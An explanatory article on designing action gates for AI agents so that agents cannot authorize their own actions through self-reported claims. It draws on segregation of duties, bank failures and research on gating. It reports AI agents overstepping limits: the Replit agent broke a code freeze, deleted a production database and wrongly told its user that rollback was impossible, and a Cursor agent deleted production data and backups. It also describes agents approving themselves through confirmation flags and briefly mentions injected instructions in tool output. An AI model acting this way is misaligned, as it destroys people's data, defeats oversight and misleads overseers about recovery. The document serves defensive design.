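# Preventing AI Agents from Authorizing Their Own Actions Through Self-Reported Claims

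## What is an action gate, and how can an agent end up approving itself?

An action gate is a check that an AI agent's proposed action must pass before it runs. An agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands, sending payments, or changing files or customer records. Companies put gates in front of actions they might regret, such as deleting data or paying out money. The gate may be a rule in code, a second AI model, or a person who clicks "approve".

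Any gate needs information about what the action is, who asked for it and the current state of the world, and the most convenient source is very often the agent. A gate that relies on the agent's own account checks very little, because the agent can get a forbidden action approved by changing only what it writes. This can happen without anyone intending it, and tends to happen when a developer adds a field to a form and lets the agent fill it in.

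### From proposal to execution

A language model produces text and cannot delete a file or pay anyone by itself, so developers give it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a contract in which the model "never runs anything on its own". The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Ordinary program code then runs the operation with those arguments and returns the result to the model, which may then make another call.

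When a customer-service agent emits a call to refund order 1234, it is only proposing the refund. The gate then authorizes or refuses it, and the payment system moves the money only if the gate authorizes it.

Computer security had names for these roles long before agents existed. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the component that makes an access decision the *policy decision point* and the component that enforces it the *policy enforcement point*. It calls the source of the data used to make the decision the *policy information point*. A developer can keep decision and enforcement separate from the agent and still accidentally make the agent the information point.

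A gate can meet a strict formal definition and still let an agent approve itself. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines the gate as a function, authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L). T is the tool call with its parameters and context, P is a record of the agent's identity and limits, and Π is the policy. The function returns a decision D (allow, deny or escalate) and a signed log entry L. The same inputs must always give the same decision, an expired identity or a missing policy must lead to a denial, and the call must be unable to run unless D is "allow". These requirements are sensible, but none of them ensures that the inputs are true. If the agent writes a false statement into T that satisfies the policy, the function will approve the call every time and sign the log entry.

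### One refund gate, built twice

Suppose a retailer lets its agent refund up to $500, provided that the company has verified the customer's identity and the customer has returned the order. A developer might write the gate like this:

```
allow the refund if
    amount <= 500
    and identity_verified == true     # the agent fills this in
    and order_returned == true        # the agent fills this in
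```

The code includes every condition of the policy, and a reader skimming it would probably approve it. But only the limit on the amount constrains the agent. The agent writes the amount too, but the payment system pays exactly that sum, so the number is part of the action and a request for $600 fails. The other two lines only check that the agent wrote "true". An agent that skipped the identity check, or treated a customer's "I posted it yesterday" as a completed return, still gets its refund through.

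Both fields are self-reports. A self-report is any statement the agent writes about its action, its authority, the state of the world or its results. It is still a self-report if someone else passes it on.

The same policy can also look like this:

```
allow the refund if
    amount <= 500
    and the identity system shows a verified customer in this session
    and the order database shows that this customer owns the order
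    and the warehouse record shows that the order came back
```

Here the gate sends the queries, and the agent cannot edit the answers. The extra line about ownership matters because the agent still supplies the order number. Without that line, the agent could name another customer's returned order, and a genuine warehouse record would then support the wrong refund. Independent evidence is therefore information that the gate obtains itself and that the agent cannot write, alter or select.

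The form-reading version occurs in practice. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting models to outside software. From a sample of 1,000 repositories in the protocol's official registry, they estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own (95% interval 82–95%). A further 8.9% have a step that the model can complete without a human, by passing a confirmation argument or token. Of 168 tools that by default prompt the user before a destructive action, 130 still run when the user's application cannot relay the prompt, and 100 of those fall back to a flag that the model can set.

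Yao and colleagues also observed this. They built a small server whose delete tool required a confirmation flag, connected it to several agent programs, and asked them to delete a note titled "old draft". In the coding agent opencode and four software kits for building agents, the model set the flag and the note was deleted. The user had asked for that deletion, so these runs did no harm, but the flag would have looked the same if the model had picked the wrong note.

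Many customer-service agents are restrained only by written instructions that they must apply to themselves. In the retail part of *τ²-Bench* (2025), a widely used test for such agents, the policy tells the agent to authenticate each customer by email, or by name and zip code, and to obtain an explicit yes before it changes the database. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such setups often lack a separate check at the moment of action, and adds one. Its gate checks, for instance, whether the order belongs to the authenticated user, whether the customer has received the goods and whether the refund goes to a payment method on record. The gate relies on a ledger that contains only results returned by tools, so the agent's unsupported claims never enter it. The agent still has some influence over the evidence, because it chooses which records to look up and the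 gate does not treat missing evidence as a violation unless a rule expressly requires that evidence.

The gate that Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built for the same test is closer to the record-checking refund gate. Before each call it takes its own snapshot of the retailer's database and derives from it the facts the policy needs. The agent writes neither rules nor approval records. Across the retail, airline and telecom tasks, with five models acting as the agent, the gate stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 572 lacked authority: 338 would have changed records without the customer's confirmation and 268 touched something the customer did not own, with some failing on both counts. When the same models ran without the gate, at least 33 forbidden calls went through and changed data. (The totals differ so much partly because stopped calls include malformed requests and repeated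 attempts.)

No forbidden call ran with the gate in place, but this result is nearly guaranteed because the same policy determines which calls are blocked and which are counted as forbidden. An AI judge that compared each conversation with the full written policy provides a better measure. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 5.6% with it, though this is rough evidence because the judge was itself one of the tested models. The gate also reduced the share of tasks completed from 72.7% to 68.9%, or to 70.9% when it explained its refusals. All five models were small, so the counts are a poor guide to how often a frontier model would attempt forbidden calls.

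### Claims about authority and claims about facts

The two refund conditions are both about facts: who the customer is and where the parcel is. A claim such as "this is a test database" is also about a fact. A gate usually has to settle claims about authority too, such as "the user approved this", by checking whether somebody with the right to decide has approved the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature that replaces most permission prompts in the company's coding agent with automatic review, and it gives an invented example of each kind of claim. An agent might argue that an action is safe "because the user implicitly approved it earlier", which is a claim about authority, or that a target is "definitely agent-owned", which is a claim about a fact.

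The distinction matters because the evidence comes from different places. Only the customer can settle whether she wants an exchange, so her answer has to reach the gate without passing through the agent. In the system of Sankar and colleagues, she confirms on a trusted screen. But her statement about whether her parcel arrived is no better evidence than the agent's. *PolicyGuide* (2026) applies this distinction in its rules for judging an agent's workflow. A fact counts as established only when a tool result confirms it, whatever the user or the agent asserted, while the user's choices and consent are handled separately.

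A valid approval also doesn't prevent harm when the agent has a fact wrong. A developer may sincerely tell an agent to wipe the test database, but if the agent is connected to the live one, it will erase the live data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a report on a Russian security news site, describes a mistake of this kind from July 2026, in which Claude Opus 5 took a production (live) database for a test database and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the contents.

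Self-reports can still be useful. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a check that compares the agent's claims, stated in a fixed form (the purpose, the records affected, the level of risk), with facts that the server holds. A contradiction leads to denial and a gap leads to review. Where the server lacks a fact, the check does not accept the model's assertion in its place. If the agent declares high uncertainty, the case goes to review, but declaring low uncertainty does not help it get approval. In 136 scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, the full check let through none of the 96 flat contradictions. This shows that the software follows its specification, but not how well it would work in daily use.

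### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. He had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without his permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent ran destructive commands anyway and wiped the production database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable.

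SaaStr says Lemkin had given eleven warnings in capital letters, but they existed only in the conversation. No component outside the agent checked its commands against the freeze, so the agent both proposed commands and decided whether they were allowed. The commands could reach live data because development and production shared a database, which SaaStr had not realized. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint of 20 July that there was no way to enforce a freeze in such products. He added that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted the complaint.

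The agent also falsely claimed that a rollback, which restores a database to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version. On 19 July Lemkin posted that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". SaaStr says the claim nearly prevented the recovery of the data. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns that in security work, plausible explanations from AI systems become substitutes for evidence. Lemkin could check the agent's claim simply by trying the rollback.

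Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development from production databases, improve rollbacks and add a mode for planning without touching code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent edits the development database, and a published application has its own production database. Changes to the development database's structure, including deleted tables and columns, still carry over to production when the user publishes. Even so, the separation helps more than another warning would have, because an agent that confuses the two databases no longer runs a test command directly on live data.

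### False without a lie

Lemkin thought the agent might have made up the rollback claim or might not have known what recovery options existed. SaaStr calls the claim deception, but the same account notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks, which would explain a confident wrong answer. The agent's explanation of the deletion, that it "panicked" when it saw empty query results, does not help much because it is also a self-report.

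Anthropic's account of auto mode describes several ways an agent can come to take a dangerous action, two of which involve neither malice nor an attacker. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test one. In overeager behavior, it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, perhaps by using a credential it found. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a case that looks like overeagerness. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit an obstacle during a routine task in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. According to Jeremy Crane, founder of the affected company, PocketOS, it then acted on its own initiative and deleted the production database and its volume-level backups with a single call.

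Either route can produce a false entry in a form. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If a gate had required the agent to state whether the job belonged to the user, the agent would probably have said yes without lying. Checking who had started the job would have shown whether that was true.

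## What does segregation of duties separate, and when do two approvers fail?

Accountants dealt with self-approval long before AI agents existed. A clerk who can approve an invoice, pay it and record the payment can steal from the company without help, and nobody else is well placed to notice the clerk's honest mistakes. The usual remedy is segregation of duties, the principle that no single party should authorize, execute and record the same transaction. Banks rely on it heavily, and some of their costliest failures happened because duties weren't separated or because the separate people all relied on the same thing.

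### The four duties

McGill University's *Internal Controls*, a typical set of financial rules for an organization, divides three responsibilities among different people: authorizing a transaction, recording it in the accounts, and handling the cash or goods involved (custody). It also requires reconciliation, a periodic comparison of source documents with the data in the accounting system. Accountants often count reconciliation as a fourth duty to separate, because the comparison proves little if the person who made the entries also does it.

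Suppose a company buys office chairs for $8,000. A manager approves the order, a treasurer sends the money, and a bookkeeper enters the invoice and the payment. At the end of the month a fourth employee compares the books with the bank statement and the delivery notes. If one person takes over two of these jobs, a particular kind of theft or error becomes easier:

| One person holds | What that person could do |
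|---|---|
| Authorization and custody | Approve a payment to a friend's company and send it. The bookkeeper sees a payment with a proper approval. |
| Authorization and recording | Approve an invoice for chairs that never arrived and book it as an ordinary expense. The treasurer pays in good faith. |
| Custody and recording | Pocket a customer's payment and mark the debt as uncollectable. |
| Authorization and reconciliation | Approve an improper purchase and explain away the mismatch at the end of the month. |
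| Custody and reconciliation | Take cash from the safe and report that the count agrees with the books. |
| Recording and reconciliation | Type $80,000 instead of $8,000 and overlook the extra zero again when comparing. |

Most of these schemes leave evidence that someone else can find. For example, the invoice for the missing chairs has no delivery note, so the fraud lasts only until an independent person looks for one. The typing error isn't dishonest, but the bookkeeper may well miss it again on a second reading because they remember what the figure should have been.

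COSO, a committee of accounting and finance associations, publishes the framework that many companies use to design their internal controls. Under the framework, management segregates incompatible duties and, where that is not practical, develops alternative controls. Each organization therefore has to work out which of its duties are incompatible. The Open University's *The COSO framework* lists the separation of custody from accounting first, and gives as the reason that power in the hands of one or a few people creates a high risk of fraud.

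US federal agencies follow *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, which is published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The 2014 edition described the aim of segregation as ensuring that no one individual controls all key aspects of a transaction. The 2025 edition puts more emphasis on preventive controls, which stop a bad transaction before it happens. Approval is a preventive control. Reconciliation is usually a detective control, which finds the problem afterwards. That may be good enough for a wrong entry in the accounts, but it is much less useful for a deleted database without a backup.

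An AI agent can easily end up with all four duties. In the refund example, an agent with a payment tool has custody because it can start a payment. If the gate believes whatever the agent enters under "order returned", the agent effectively authorizes the refund as well. It does the recording if it writes the case note, and the reconciliation if a supervisor later asks it whether the refund was correct. The Replit agent came close to holding all four duties, since it ran the commands, made its own decision about the freeze and reported on the damage.

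### Maker-checker, step by step

Banks apply the principle to individual transactions through a procedure that they call maker-checker. One person enters the transaction and another must approve it before it takes effect. In a typical payment system it works like this:

1. The maker enters the payee, the amount and the purpose. The system stores the entry as pending, and no money moves.
2. The system offers the entry to people who have permission to check it, and refuses the maker's own login.
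3. The checker compares the entry with the document behind it, such as a customer's signed instruction.
4. The checker approves the entry, rejects it or sends it back. If anyone edits it after that, the approval lapses.
5. The system carries out the stored entry and logs the names of both people.

Software can enforce nearly all of this, but not the comparison with the document, which is the actual check. Suppose a customer's letter asks the bank to pay $15,000 and the maker types $150,000. The screen shows a valid payment. A checker who looks only at the screen learns only what the maker typed, which is a self-report, like a field that an agent fills in. To catch the error, she needs the letter, and she needs to get it from a source other than the maker, who might attach a forged one.

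The system can make the checker open the letter by hiding the maker's figure and having her enter the amount again from the letter. It then compares the two numbers. This is slow, so it makes most sense for large payments.

The rule that the maker can't approve his own entry also has a weakness. In code, the rule lets user *u* approve transaction *x* only if *u* ≠ maker(*x*). But *u* is an account, and the computer can't tell who is using it. A maker who knows the checker's password can do both jobs, and every transaction will still pass this check. The same problem arises when two AI agents run with the same credentials, or when an agent can read the key its reviewer uses to sign approvals.

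Making an approval lapse after an edit is a form of binding, which ties an approval to the exact action approved. Without it, a maker could get a $15,000 payment to a regular supplier approved and then change the supplier's account number to his own.

### Two keys and the Clark-Wilson model

Computer security has a version of this idea called separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organizations can hold the keys. Safe-deposit boxes work this way, as do nuclear launch procedures in which two people must each give the right command. Roger Needham, a British computer scientist, pointed out in 1973 that the same arrangement would be useful inside computers. It protects against one keyholder who is careless, corrupt or deceived, but not against a forged letter that convinces both.

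In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, who worked for the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned commercial practice into a formal security model. Military computer security at the time was mostly about who could read secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about who can change their records, and how. In their model, users can change important data only by running certified procedures, such as "record a delivery" or "pay an invoice". The system keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data, and user *u* can run procedure *t* on data *d* only if (*u*, *t*, *d*) is on the list.

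Separation of duty then depends on which entries the list contains. If one procedure approves purchase orders and another pays invoices, no user should have both for the same accounts. Clark and Wilson also separated the people who set the rules from the people who work under them, so someone who certifies a procedure may not run it. The equivalent rule for an AI agent would bar it from editing the policy of any gate it is subject to.

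Clark and Wilson's example was a purchase in four steps: authorizing the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorizing payment, which should happen only if the other steps are in order. An employee who can perform every step can pay a fictitious company for goods that never existed. The books will balance, but the recorded inventory won't match what is in the warehouse, and a computer can't observe the warehouse directly. Clark and Wilson proposed giving each step to a different person, so that the records should match reality unless some of those people conspire.

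The warehouse worker's entry is a useful second check because she saw the chairs herself. If she ticked the box because the purchasing manager told her the chairs had come, the company would have two names on the record but only one source of information.

The model also treats anything a user types as untrusted until a certified procedure converts it into valid data or rejects it. Such a procedure can catch a negative price or an impossible date, but it cannot catch a plausible falsehood such as "order returned: true".

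A fixed list of permissions is awkward for a small team whose members both make and check entries. The security consultants Nash and Poland discussed a more flexible version, dynamic separation of duty, in which permission depends on what has already happened to the transaction. Any clerk may check a payment except the one who made it. They also examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions. It enforced a sensible policy that included separation of duty, but it failed both the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria and Clark and Wilson's rules. Meeting formal criteria is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a system separates duties.

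### Barings: one man on both sides

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of trading by Nick Leeson, an employee in Singapore. Hansard (1995), the official record of the British parliament, contains finance minister Kenneth Clarke's statement on the inquiry's findings. Leeson was general manager and head trader of the Singapore subsidiary, and he also ran its back office, which processed the paperwork for the trades. A back office normally compares a trader's reports with the exchange's, so Leeson was in charge of checking his own reports.

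Barings had authorized Leeson to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying on one and selling on the other, which carries little risk. Instead, he bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) says that his control of both trading and settlement let him manipulate the number and details of his transactions and hide the losses in secret accounts. The cumulative loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. By 27 February 1995 it was £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought it to £927 million.

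Leeson still needed cash, because a futures exchange demands deposits from traders whose positions lose money. Most of the cash came from London, so the transfers did have a separate approver. This may be the more instructive half of the story for anyone designing an action gate. Clarke told parliament that London advanced the money without independently checking whether the requests were valid or trying to match them to a known trading position. Managers generally believed they were lending to clients, but they didn't ask why they had apparently lent those clients more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the funding had reached twice the group's capital just before the collapse.

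The Reserve Bank of Australia found it puzzling that experienced bankers missed this, but offered a partial explanation. Leeson's permitted business involved exceptionally large positions that were riskless in theory, so heavy trading and large demands for cash looked normal. His reported profits should have looked odd because they were very high for a low-risk business, but nobody in management challenged them until it was too late. Staff in London had some information about the account in which he hid the losses, but nobody analyzed it.

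Barings had also been warned by its internal auditors, who reviewed the Singapore office in August 1994 and recommended that Leeson give up running the back office. The bank failed to carry this out. At the end of that year, the hidden loss was still well below the group's recorded capital of about £350 million, and the Reserve Bank of Australia thought that discovering it then might have saved the bank. The outside auditor in Singapore judged the subsidiary's controls satisfactory, which Clarke said was "not easy to reconcile" with the lack of segregation.

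Leeson declined to cooperate with the inquiry, legal obstacles kept relevant documents in Singapore, and the investigators could not establish his motives or whether he acted alone. A separate back office would not have been enough by itself. Its staff would also have had to take their figures from the exchange, and traders later caused heavy losses at Allfirst and Société Générale even though both had separate back offices.

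### Punjab National Bank: a message without a ledger entry

In February 2018, Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned bank in India, disclosed about $1.8 billion in fraudulent transactions at a single branch in Mumbai. Employees there had issued letters of undertaking for a group of diamond companies. In these letters, a bank guarantees its customer's borrowing from another bank, usually abroad. The weak point was between two computer systems, because the branch sent the letters over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions, but never entered them in the bank's core ledger.

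The two systems had no automatic link, so a properly authenticated SWIFT message could commit the bank to paying millions of dollars without any record in its own books. India's Central Bureau of Investigation accused a deputy manager, by then retired, and a more junior employee.

No matter who holds the maker and checker roles at a SWIFT terminal, their approvals cover only the message. The checker can confirm that the payee, amount and wording are what the maker should have sent. The ledger shows whether the customer has a credit limit and has put up any security. Even two honest employees could approve a bad guarantee if neither checked the ledger, and two dishonest employees would have no reason to check it. A nightly comparison of outgoing SWIFT messages with the ledger, run by someone outside the branch, should have exposed the first missing entry within a day.

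A comparison of roughly this kind led to the discovery, though by accident and years late. According to the bank's complaint to investigators, the companies asked for new guarantees in January 2018, and a branch official told them to deposit the full amount in cash as security. When they objected that they had never had to do this for earlier guarantees, the branch searched its records and found no trace of those guarantees. In February 2018, India's central bank said it had warned banks about possible misuse of SWIFT at least three times since August 2016.

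### Citibank: three approvers and one misunderstanding

Citibank sent a mistaken payment on 11 August 2020 after all three people who reviewed it misunderstood the same screen. There was no fraud, and no approver was missing.

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan that a group of lenders had made to the cosmetics company Revlon in 2016. The Second Circuit's ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022) recounts the events, largely in the words of the trial judge, Jesse Furman. Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in a new one, and Revlon had decided to pay all the lenders the interest due up to that day. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to enter this. Staff had to enter it as though Revlon were paying off the whole loan, then direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that only the interest would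 leave the bank.

Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure, which adds a third person to maker-checker. The maker typed the payment into Flexcube, the checker verified it, and a senior manager in Delaware gave the final approval. The maker and the checker both worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor. The checker was the team manager who had told the maker to process the transaction, so both had started from the same instructions.

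Flexcube sent payments to outside recipients by default. Judge Furman explained in his 2021 opinion that the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields, labeled "principal", "front" and "fund", to keep the principal in the bank. He filled in only "principal", which was an understandable reading of the label, and the checker and the senior manager read it the same way. Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it gave no amount. The interest was going to leave, so the warning matched what they expected.

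Formally, the procedure worked as designed, with three different people taking part in the right order. Any of them might have caught a typing error, but they all held the same false belief about what a field did, so none of them could catch that mistake.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that each reviewer overlooks a given error with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* reviewers then overlook it with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.1 and three reviewers, that is 1 in 1,000. Now add a probability *q* that all the reviewers share a misunderstanding that hides the error. The chance that it gets through becomes

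*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ.

If *q* is 2%, three reviewers miss the error about 2.1% of the time, roughly twenty times as often as before. A fourth reviewer lowers this to about 2.0%. These numbers are invented, but in general, once a shared misunderstanding is the main risk, adding reviewers prone to the same misunderstanding hardly helps. Several copies of one AI model that read the same description of an action are likely to misunderstand it in the same way.

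Citibank had better evidence available. Revlon had sent it only the money for the interest payments. The principal wasn't due until 2023, and Revlon had not given the written notice that the loan agreement required before any early repayment. A program that added up the outgoing wires and compared the total with the money received from Revlon would have found a difference of hundreds of millions of dollars. It would have needed to read the wires themselves, because the Flexcube entry looked like a full repayment even when the staff did everything correctly.

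The bank discovered the error the next day and asked for the principal back. Managers acting for some of the lenders refused to return roughly $500 million. Shares in the loan had been trading at 20% to 30% of face value, so the managers had a strong incentive to keep the money. Judge Furman ruled in their favor in 2021. In September 2022 the Second Circuit vacated his judgment and sent the case back, because the managers had notice of the mistake and the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a running record of the case, lists settlements with all ten lenders that December, more than two years after Citibank's staff approved the payment.

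### The limits of separation, and some substitutes

Separating duties between people is not enough if they share a login, depend on the same records or misunderstand the same thing. A useful test of any approver is what she can see that the maker didn't give her. The Barings managers in London who approved the transfers looked at little beyond Leeson's requests, and Citibank's approvers looked at the maker's screen.

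Collusion is the obvious way around segregation of duties, since two people who agree to steal can each approve the other's part. The 2014 Green Book acknowledged that segregation cannot absolutely prevent fraud because of collusion. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people for each transaction at random, so that conspirators could not count on being paired. This makes collusion riskier, at least in an organization with enough staff to choose from.

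Management override is harder to deal with. A manager may order a subordinate to approve something, or may have the system rights to skip the check. Reporting lines therefore matter as much as job titles. Leeson was general manager of the subsidiary, so if Barings had appointed someone else to run the back office but left that person reporting to him, the separation would have been mostly nominal. An AI agent that can change its reviewer's instructions, or choose which reviewer handles its request, has similar authority over the check.

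Separating duties also takes staff and money. A shop with three employees can't give four duties to four people, and even a large company may not want to pay for a second signature on every small purchase. For these cases, COSO allows alternative controls, which accountants usually call compensating controls. The shop's owner might open the bank statement before the bookkeeper sees it, count the cash unannounced, or set a limit above which the bookkeeper can't pay alone. Some banks make traders take two consecutive weeks of leave so that someone else runs the desk, because many hidden positions need daily attention to stay hidden.

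With AI agents, a second model is cheap, so a company can have one review every action. But the company may still have to build a connection to a warehouse record, a bank balance or a customer's own confirmation to give the second model evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

Many compensating controls also work after the fact, so they depend on losses growing slowly. That was a poor assumption even for human traders. The Reserve Bank of Australia noted that a quarter of the eventual gross losses at Barings arose on a single day. The PocketOS deletion took a single call, and a month-end reconciliation would not have restored the data. For actions like that, the comparison with independent records must happen before the action is allowed.

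## When does a gate become self-authorization?

Many gates combine the agent's statements with evidence from elsewhere, so a developer can't assume that a gate prevents self-authorization just because it checks a record. A gate might look up the warehouse record, find no parcel, and approve the refund anyway because the agent said the scanner was down. A developer can test for self-authorization fairly simply by examining the gate rather than the agent's honesty.

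### The collapse test

A gate's decision depends on up to three inputs:

G(*a*, *r*, *e*) = allow or deny

Here *a* is the action exactly as it will run, *r* is the self-report, and *e* is the independent evidence.

The gate has collapsed on a policy condition, such as "the customer returned the order", if at least one possible *r* still leads to "allow" when that condition is false, every other condition holds, and *e* shows all of this correctly.

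This is a worst-case test. If some *r* would get a false refund through, the gate has collapsed, even if the agent has described a thousand refunds accurately and never written that *r*. The company is then relying on the agent's accuracy.

The test assumes that *e* is correct, because incorrect evidence is a separate problem with a different fix. If a warehouse worker scans the wrong parcel, the gate will approve a refund for goods that never came back, whatever the agent writes. Better scanning would prevent that, but it wouldn't fix a gate that lets the agent's explanation override the scan.

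Programmers have long known about a problem closely related to collapse. *Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision*, from the US research organization MITRE, describes a protection mechanism that an untrusted actor can bypass by changing an input it relies on. A typical example is a website that identifies administrators by a cookie, a small piece of data that visitors can edit in their own browsers. Developers should distrust an agent's text for the same reason, but they may forget to because the agent is part of their own system.

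If the gate is ordinary code, a developer can usually settle the question by tracing each condition to its data source. A reviewer model is harder to test. One successful *r* is enough to prove collapse, but because *r* can be any text, even a thousand failed attempts don't prove that none would succeed. The surest remedy is to decide the condition without showing the reviewer *r*.

### One condition at a time

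A gate can be sound on one condition and collapsed on another. Consider a refund gate that a developer has only partly repaired:

| Condition | What the gate reads | Can a false statement gain approval? |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is at most $500 | The amount in the payment call, which the payment system pays exactly | No |
| The company has verified the customer's identity | A field that the agent fills in | Yes |
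| The order came back | The warehouse record | No |

Someone who contacts the retailer pretending to be Ms. Lee could get the refund for a parcel that Ms. Lee returned. The warehouse record would be genuine and the amount within the limit. The limit caps the loss from each refund, but twenty such refunds would cost up to $10,000.

The gate also has to require that all three conditions are met. Suppose instead that a reviewer scores each condition from 0 to 10 and approves refunds that total at least 21. An order that was never returned scores 2 on the return, but the agent's persuasive account of the customer's identity scores 10 and the small amount scores another 10, so the refund passes with 22. A reviewer model that gives a single overall verdict may also be letting strong conditions offset a failed one, and the verdict alone won't show it.

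Some recent designs judge each argument of a tool call separately. In *ToolFence* (2026), a controller outside the agent labels every argument as coming from the user, a named tool, or the model itself. The reviewer is instructed to treat a value from the user as strong support, and it denies when uncertain.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) explains why different arguments need different origins. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the file's identifier may have to come from a search because the user doesn't know it, but the recipient must not come from the search. If the search result also contains a request to send a copy to a stranger, that text can prompt the agent to propose the email but can't authorize it. The system built on this principle kept successful attacks to 0.63% or less in its four main test settings. Those attacks used instructions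 planted in outside content, so the figure is weak evidence about agents that misstate facts on their own.

### How much a claim is worth

An agent's claim of authority may be weak evidence even when nobody is trying to cheat. In an invented example, 90% of the actions an agent proposes are authorized. The agent claims authority for 99% of the authorized actions. It also claims authority for 90% of the unauthorized ones, mostly because it has misunderstood what it may do. The company keeps separate approval records that the agent can't write. A matching record exists for 98% of authorized actions and, because of occasional errors, 0.1% of unauthorized ones.

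Out of 10,000 proposed actions, 9,000 are then authorized and 1,000 are not:

| What the gate finds | Authorized actions | Unauthorized actions | Chance that the action is authorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent claims authority | 8,910 | 900 | about 91% |
| The agent makes no claim | 90 | 100 | about 47% |
| A record is present | 8,820 | 1 | about 99.99% |
| No record is present | 180 | 999 | about 15% |

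The claim raises the probability that an action is authorized only from 90% to 91%. A gate that allows every action with a claim lets through 900 of the 1,000 unauthorized actions. A gate that requires the record lets through one, but it also stops 180 legitimate actions whose records are missing, and someone will have to handle those.

The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a piece of evidence turns up in authorized cases as in unauthorized ones. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of authorization after seeing the evidence equal the odds before multiplied by this ratio. The odds start at 9 to 1. The claim has a ratio of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, which raises the odds to 9.9 to 1. The record has a ratio of 0.98/0.001 = 980, which raises them to 8,820 to 1.

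The ratio of 1.1 may also fall. If training or trial and error teaches the agent that claims get actions approved, it may start claiming authority in 99% of unauthorized cases too. The ratio would then be 1, and a claim would provide no evidence that the action was authorized.

### Why more readers don't help

A natural response is to have a better model read the agent's statement, or several models. Information theory sets a limit on what this can achieve. Let *W* be the truth about whether the action is authorized, *R* the self-report, and *V* the verdict of a reader who knows nothing else about the case. The three form a chain, *W* → *R* → *V*, because the truth can affect the verdict only through what the agent wrote. The data processing inequality then states that

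*I*(*W*; *V*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *R*)

where *I* is mutual information, the average amount that one quantity reveals about another. The proof is short. The information that *R* and *V* together carry about *W* can be split in two ways:

*I*(*W*; *R*) + *I*(*W*; *V* | *R*) = *I*(*W*; *V*) + *I*(*W*; *R* | *V*)

The second term on the left is zero, because the verdict is independent of the truth once the text is given. The last term on the right can't be negative, so *I*(*W*; *V*) can't exceed *I*(*W*; *R*).

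In the invented example, the initial uncertainty about whether an action is authorized is 0.47 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The agent's claim removes 0.016 bits on average, or about 3%, and no reader, however intelligent, can do better than that from the claim alone. The approval record removes 0.39 bits on average, or about 84%.

The inequality also holds if *V* stands for the combined verdicts of ten reviewers. Suppose each reviewer approves whenever it sees the claim. Someone who mistook the verdicts for ten independent checks would multiply the odds by 1.1 ten times and get a 96% chance that the action is authorized. The correct figure is still 91%, because nine of the verdicts only repeat the tenth.

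Extra readers can still correct each other's misreadings. A real self-report is also longer than a yes or no, so a careful reader may spot a contradiction that a careless one misses. Experiments would have to show how close a good judge comes to the limit, but the judge can exceed it only with information from outside the self-report, such as the action itself or a database.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, reach a similar conclusion without using probabilities. They describe weakly supported statements that pass through a trusted interface and gain the status of observations, although nobody has observed anything new. In their example, an agent calls a "risk expert" tool that is really another language model, and the software records the answer as it would a database result. Replacing the expert with a stronger model doesn't help, because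 its answer is still generated text. Their proof that such circular support is inevitable assumes that the software treats all tool results alike, so a system that separates generated text from observations can avoid it.

Treating database queries as observations is only partly right, because a query returns whatever is in the database. If the agent wrote the entry, the gate is still relying on a self-report.

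### Less obvious routes to collapse

Code reviewers can easily spot a form field that the agent fills in, but the agent's claim is harder to recognize when it reaches the gate through someone else. Suppose an agent tells a support worker that the manager has approved a refund, and the worker types "approved by manager" into the ticket. A human wrote the ticket, but the agent is still the only source for the approval.

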